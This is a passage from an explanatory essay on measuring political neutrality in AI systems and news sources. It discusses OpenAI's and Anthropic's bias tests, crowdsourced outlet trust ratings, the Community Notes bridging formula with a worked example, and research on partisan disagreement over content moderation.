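### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for even-handedness

Companies that sell AI to the government need some evidence of neutrality, and the two best-known developers published tests in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI checked the answers for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying a user's charged language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage without good reason.

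OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, explaining that separate systems retrieve and select the sources.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one kind of pair, the model had to argue for the Democrats' approach to an issue and then for the Republicans'. Another model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing arguments and how often they refused. The main grader was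 Claude, which could favour Anthropic's models, but Anthropic checked the results with a grader from OpenAI. The companies have since replaced the models in both tests.

Anthropic did not score which outlets a model relied on either. A chatbot could do well on this test by writing two equally thorough essays, one for each party, even if it took the facts in both from the same eight left-leaning pages. Yet both companies' products choose sources. The ACLU quotes OpenAI's published guidelines, under which ChatGPT should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources", so someone or something has to decide which sources are reliable.

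M-26-04 lists the results of prompt-pair tests as an example of what an agency may request, so a vendor could submit good scores that don't show anything about its sources. An agency could also ask the vendor to run the same pairs with search switched on and record every page the search returned and every page the model cited. Officials could then see whether the search system or the model had narrowed the range of outlets. The Energy Department's clause already refers to test suites that the government defines or approves, so the department could require this without changing its contracts.

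## Ratings by politically balanced panels

Many people would trust neither a federal official nor an AI company to decide which sources are neutral. Some researchers would ask ordinary people instead, and give the left and the right an equal say.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study how people judge news, tested the idea in 2018, after Facebook announced that it would survey its users about which outlets they trusted. They asked 1,010 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and later 970 more from a sample that resembled the country's population, how well they knew 60 news websites and how much they trusted each one. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same sites. Lin and colleagues, who later reused the fact-checkers' ratings, describe the list as containing 20 mainstream outlets, 22 "hyperpartisan" sites with slanted coverage of real events, and 18 sites that published fake news.

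MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average trust ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column weights the parties equally.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about mainstream outlets but hardly at all about hyperpartisan and fake sites. Partisans even rated the other side's television network above some of their own side's websites. Converted to the same scale, the scores in CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019) are 2.4 for CNN and 2.1 for Breitbart among Republicans, and 2.4 for Fox News and 1.8 for Crooks and Liars, a left-wing site, among Democrats. With the parties weighted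 equally, every mainstream outlet but one scored higher than every hyperpartisan and fake site, and the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers'.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks because the list contained three very different kinds of site. Suppose fact-checkers rated the 20 mainstream outlets two points above the other 40 on average, with a standard deviation of half a point within each group. A panel that gave every mainstream outlet one score and all the other sites a lower one would reach a correlation of 0.88 without distinguishing between any of the mainstream outlets. The real panel also gave hyperpartisan and fake sites the same score of 1.8, so it did not separate slanted coverage of real events from invented news. Pennycook and Rand suggested using the scores mainly to push the least trusted sites down, and the results don't support much more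 than that.

### Sites that few people know

Only about 15% of respondents knew a typical hyperpartisan site and 9% a typical fake one, so most of the low ratings came from people who had never heard of the site. Facebook planned to count only ratings from people familiar with an outlet, but the people who know a fake news site mostly like it. Republicans who knew the sites gave hyperpartisan ones 2.8 and mainstream ones 2.6, while Democrats who knew them gave hyperpartisan ones 2.5 and mainstream ones 3.3. In *Crowdsourcing Judgments of News Source Quality*, an early version of the paper, Pennycook and Rand (2018) found that if only familiar raters counted, 30% of mainstream sites would score below the most trusted fake one.

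The panel therefore worked partly because people distrust names they don't recognise. This distrust helps when the name belongs to a hoax site, but it would also lower the rating of the regional newspaper with the jail report, which hardly anyone in another state has heard of. Pennycook and Rand suggest showing people some of an outlet's articles before they rate it, which would help but would make rating thousands of outlets much more expensive.

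Later work mostly supports the basic result. In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2019) investigated whether people would rate strategically if they knew that their answers had consequences. Partisans still largely agreed about sources after learning that their ratings could affect social media feeds. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* examined individual headlines instead of outlets, and found that small, politically balanced groups could predict whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. Nobody seems to have repeated the 60-outlet survey with the outlets of 2026. Rand warned that the results might not carry over to countries with less press freedom.

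CJR reported a year after the announcement that Facebook had never published its own trust scores. An outlet that lost readers because of the scores could not have found out or objected.

### How Community Notes scores a note

X, formerly Twitter, runs a much larger system of this kind and publishes its data and code. In Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who built the system at Twitter, predict each rating as

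μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ

Here μ is an overall average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's own merit. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software learns the viewpoints from the ratings, by giving similar values to people who rate the same notes alike, so raters don't have to state their politics. In the original system, Twitter showed a note if *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

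In a hypothetical group of 100 equally lenient raters, 90 are on the left (viewpoint −1) and 10 are on the right (+1). A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one counts as 0, and μ is 0.25.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Share of all raters | 91% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | −0.45 | 0 |
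| Note's merit, *i*ₙ | 0.30 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 1.0 for the left and 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.1 for the right, which matches the ratings. For note B, it predicts 0.7 for everyone. Note A would win a simple vote by a wide margin and would have passed Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, but under bridging only note B appears.

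In this simplified case, *i*ₙ is the average of the two camps' ratings minus μ, so the calculation amounts to Pennycook and Rand's equal weighting. The real system is stricter because, when it fits the numbers, it penalises large values of *i*ₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. It therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to politics before it credits the note.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who did not take part in the programme. In the survey used to choose among algorithms, people who saw notes picked by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes picked by the 84% rule. A survey used to pick the best algorithm tends to overstate that algorithm's effect, and in a new survey the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. Bridging also raised the notes' helpfulness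 ratings by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Even so, nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans.

### A veto for each side

The formula does not account for why the right disliked note A. The note scores 0.30 whether it was a partisan jibe or an accurate correction of a false claim that many people on the right believe. In the second case, X leaves the false post uncorrected.

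Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of 2.3 million notes. The rate was 27.2% for notes on scams, which both sides dislike, but 7.4% on elections and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. Some unpublished notes were surely wrong or badly written, so these figures do not measure how many falsehoods went uncorrected. But they also cite a 13-country study that found the system did too little about polarising posts around elections. They note another risk, that readers find unmarked false headlines more believable when others carry a warning.

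A note needs support from both camps, so either one can block it. CJR describes a note that earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and within about a day it lost that status. This does not prove that the appeal worked. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another.

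Sorting raters into two political camps may also miss other disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line of disagreement, largely separate from left and right, that they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies. They inferred this from the topics at its extremes, mainly Covid-19 and Ukraine, and did not measure trust directly. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. A model with only one line treats the latter as unpopular, even though people at one end of the second line found them helpful. This does not show that X should publish them, since a rule that required agreement on both lines would be stricter than the present one.

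A panel can agree and still be wrong. If few raters have ever been in jail, those on the left and right may both trust the guards over the prisoners and rate the jail report as unfair. In Chen and Lee's simulations, even moderator pools that matched the US population protected Black users least. Earlier research suggests that lay people's credibility ratings follow journalists' judgments more closely than scientists', so a panel may be a poor judge of a medical site.

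Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, objects that Community Notes treats all posts alike, however much harm they could do. The charity has an interest here, because Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system, but its objection is sound. The damage from missing a harmful item (*M* in the first section) is far greater for a fake cure than for a misquoted senator, yet X requires the same score of 0.40 for both.

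### Balanced approval of AI answers

Nobody seems to have used bridging to choose the sources that an AI system retrieves or cites. The closest attempt, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to AI answers. The researchers asked 7,434 Americans for their position on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate AI answers to questions about those issues. Their definition of neutrality rules out an answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one with the most equal approval from the two sides.

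On a scale from 0 to 1, people on the liberal side of an issue gave GPT-5.4's ordinary answers an average approval rating of 0.72, and people on the conservative side gave them 0.60. When the researchers told it to give each side a paragraph, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68. Grok's ordinary answers were almost as even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but both sides rated them lower. Equal approval alone is a weak standard because an answer that everyone dislikes can meet it.

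Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue rather than by party, which avoids part of the problem of dividing everyone into two camps. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, had little to do with whether someone was generally liberal or conservative. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, though, the study did not examine which sources the answers relied on.

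To adapt bridging to sources, a developer could replace notes with outlets and rank each by its *i*ₙ. Outlets with some trust on both sides would rank above those that only one side loves, regardless of accuracy. Finding enough raters would be harder. On X, notes in Greek get a median of 19 ratings, about half the median for all notes. They are also published less often, but Andreou and Sirivianos find that most of this gap disappears after adjusting for the number of ratings. A county newspaper would also have trouble attracting enough raters.

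X has so far used AI mainly to write notes rather than to rate them. Eight AI bots write half of its notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, while people still decide which ones appear. Fewer people may now be doing that work. Indicator also describes a working paper that found that both note writing and rating declined after X introduced Grok, which many users now ask to check facts instead.

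### What the parties agree on

Bridging can only find agreement that exists. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, surveyed 3,357 Americans in December 2023 and found more agreement on hate speech than most partisans think there is. Each participant read descriptions of offensive posts and said which ones they would remove. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack, the severity of the language, and the party and occupation of the person posting.

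Democrats and Republicans both removed posts against Black people and Jews more readily than posts against white people, and both removed more posts as the language got worse. The poster's party did not affect either group's decisions. The one clear disagreement over targets was that only Democrats removed posts against Palestinians more readily than posts against white people. Yet Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove anti-Black posts, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts against Jews or white people.

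Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to take down almost any kind of post. A balanced panel could therefore broadly agree on how to rank posts from worst to mildest and still not agree on where to set the cutoff for removal.

Democrats and Republicans disagree about removing misinformation even when they are told it is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each, one favourable to each party, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false. Democrats wanted the headline removed 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Democrats described removal as censorship in 29% of their answers and Republicans in 65%.

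Some people believed the headlines, but the gap remained among those who accepted that they were false. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* likewise found that party differences persisted among people with accurate beliefs. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that favoured Republicans and 64% of those that favoured Democrats, while Republicans treated the two alike.

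Better fact-checking would not close this gap. Under the threshold formula in the first section, removing a harmful post has no downside, so anyone certain that a post was harmful would remove it. Many Republicans in the experiment apparently saw a downside to removing even a false post. Others may have thought the headlines were false but harmless. On a panel with equal numbers from each party, about 52% of votes would favour removal, and a slight change in who turned up could reverse the result.

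Community Notes partly avoids this dispute because it adds information and leaves the post up. A chatbot could similarly cite a doubtful outlet with a warning, but it would still have to leave most pages out of each answer.

### Letting each user set the filter

If people roughly agree on which items are worse but not on where to set the threshold, each user could set their own. A balanced panel or a rating company would supply the scores. This division of labour resembles the one Jeffrey proposed. A chatbot searches separately for each user, so personal settings could apply to retrieval, though not to training data. Such settings might also satisfy the federal rules on neutral AI, which allow for a slant the user has requested.

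Re-ranking a feed by credibility is not especially difficult. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) describes a program that moves more credible posts up a social media feed while keeping the order as close as possible to the original. It does not need to know how the platform ranked the posts, so it could run in a browser extension, using credibility scores that are tailored to the user and stay on the user's computer. The paper's test used the same scores for everyone. These combined Community Notes ratings with verdicts from GPT-4o, and counted each helpful rating as one vote, without bridging, which gives more weight to agreement between raters who usually disagree.

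Personal filters would especially help people whose views are in the minority on every panel. A Black user who finds a moderator pool too lenient could choose a stricter setting without imposing it on anyone else.

People who set their own filters may screen out whatever they dislike. The Republicans who were familiar with hyperpartisan sites trusted them slightly more than mainstream ones, so a filter based on their own trust would put those sites first. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites a study by Ronald Robertson and colleagues in *Nature*, which found that people chose to read more partisan news than Google showed them. Stray and colleagues think a few widely trusted AI systems would be better for society than rival ones for each camp. They found that the two-sided answers lowered approval by less than 10%, on average, compared with answers that took the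 reader's side, so many users might accept them. But one participant rejected a two-sided answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin", and the drop in approval reached 26% among conservatives on abortion.

A developer could limit the damage by letting users reorder sources but not hide them, or by having the chatbot show how many relevant pages the user's settings excluded. Someone who blocked the regional newspaper would then at least learn that a report on the jail existed.

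Many people would probably never open the settings. Few of CNTI's interviewees opened every link in an answer, and doing that takes much less effort than choosing a reliability threshold. Whoever set the default would still choose the sources for most users.
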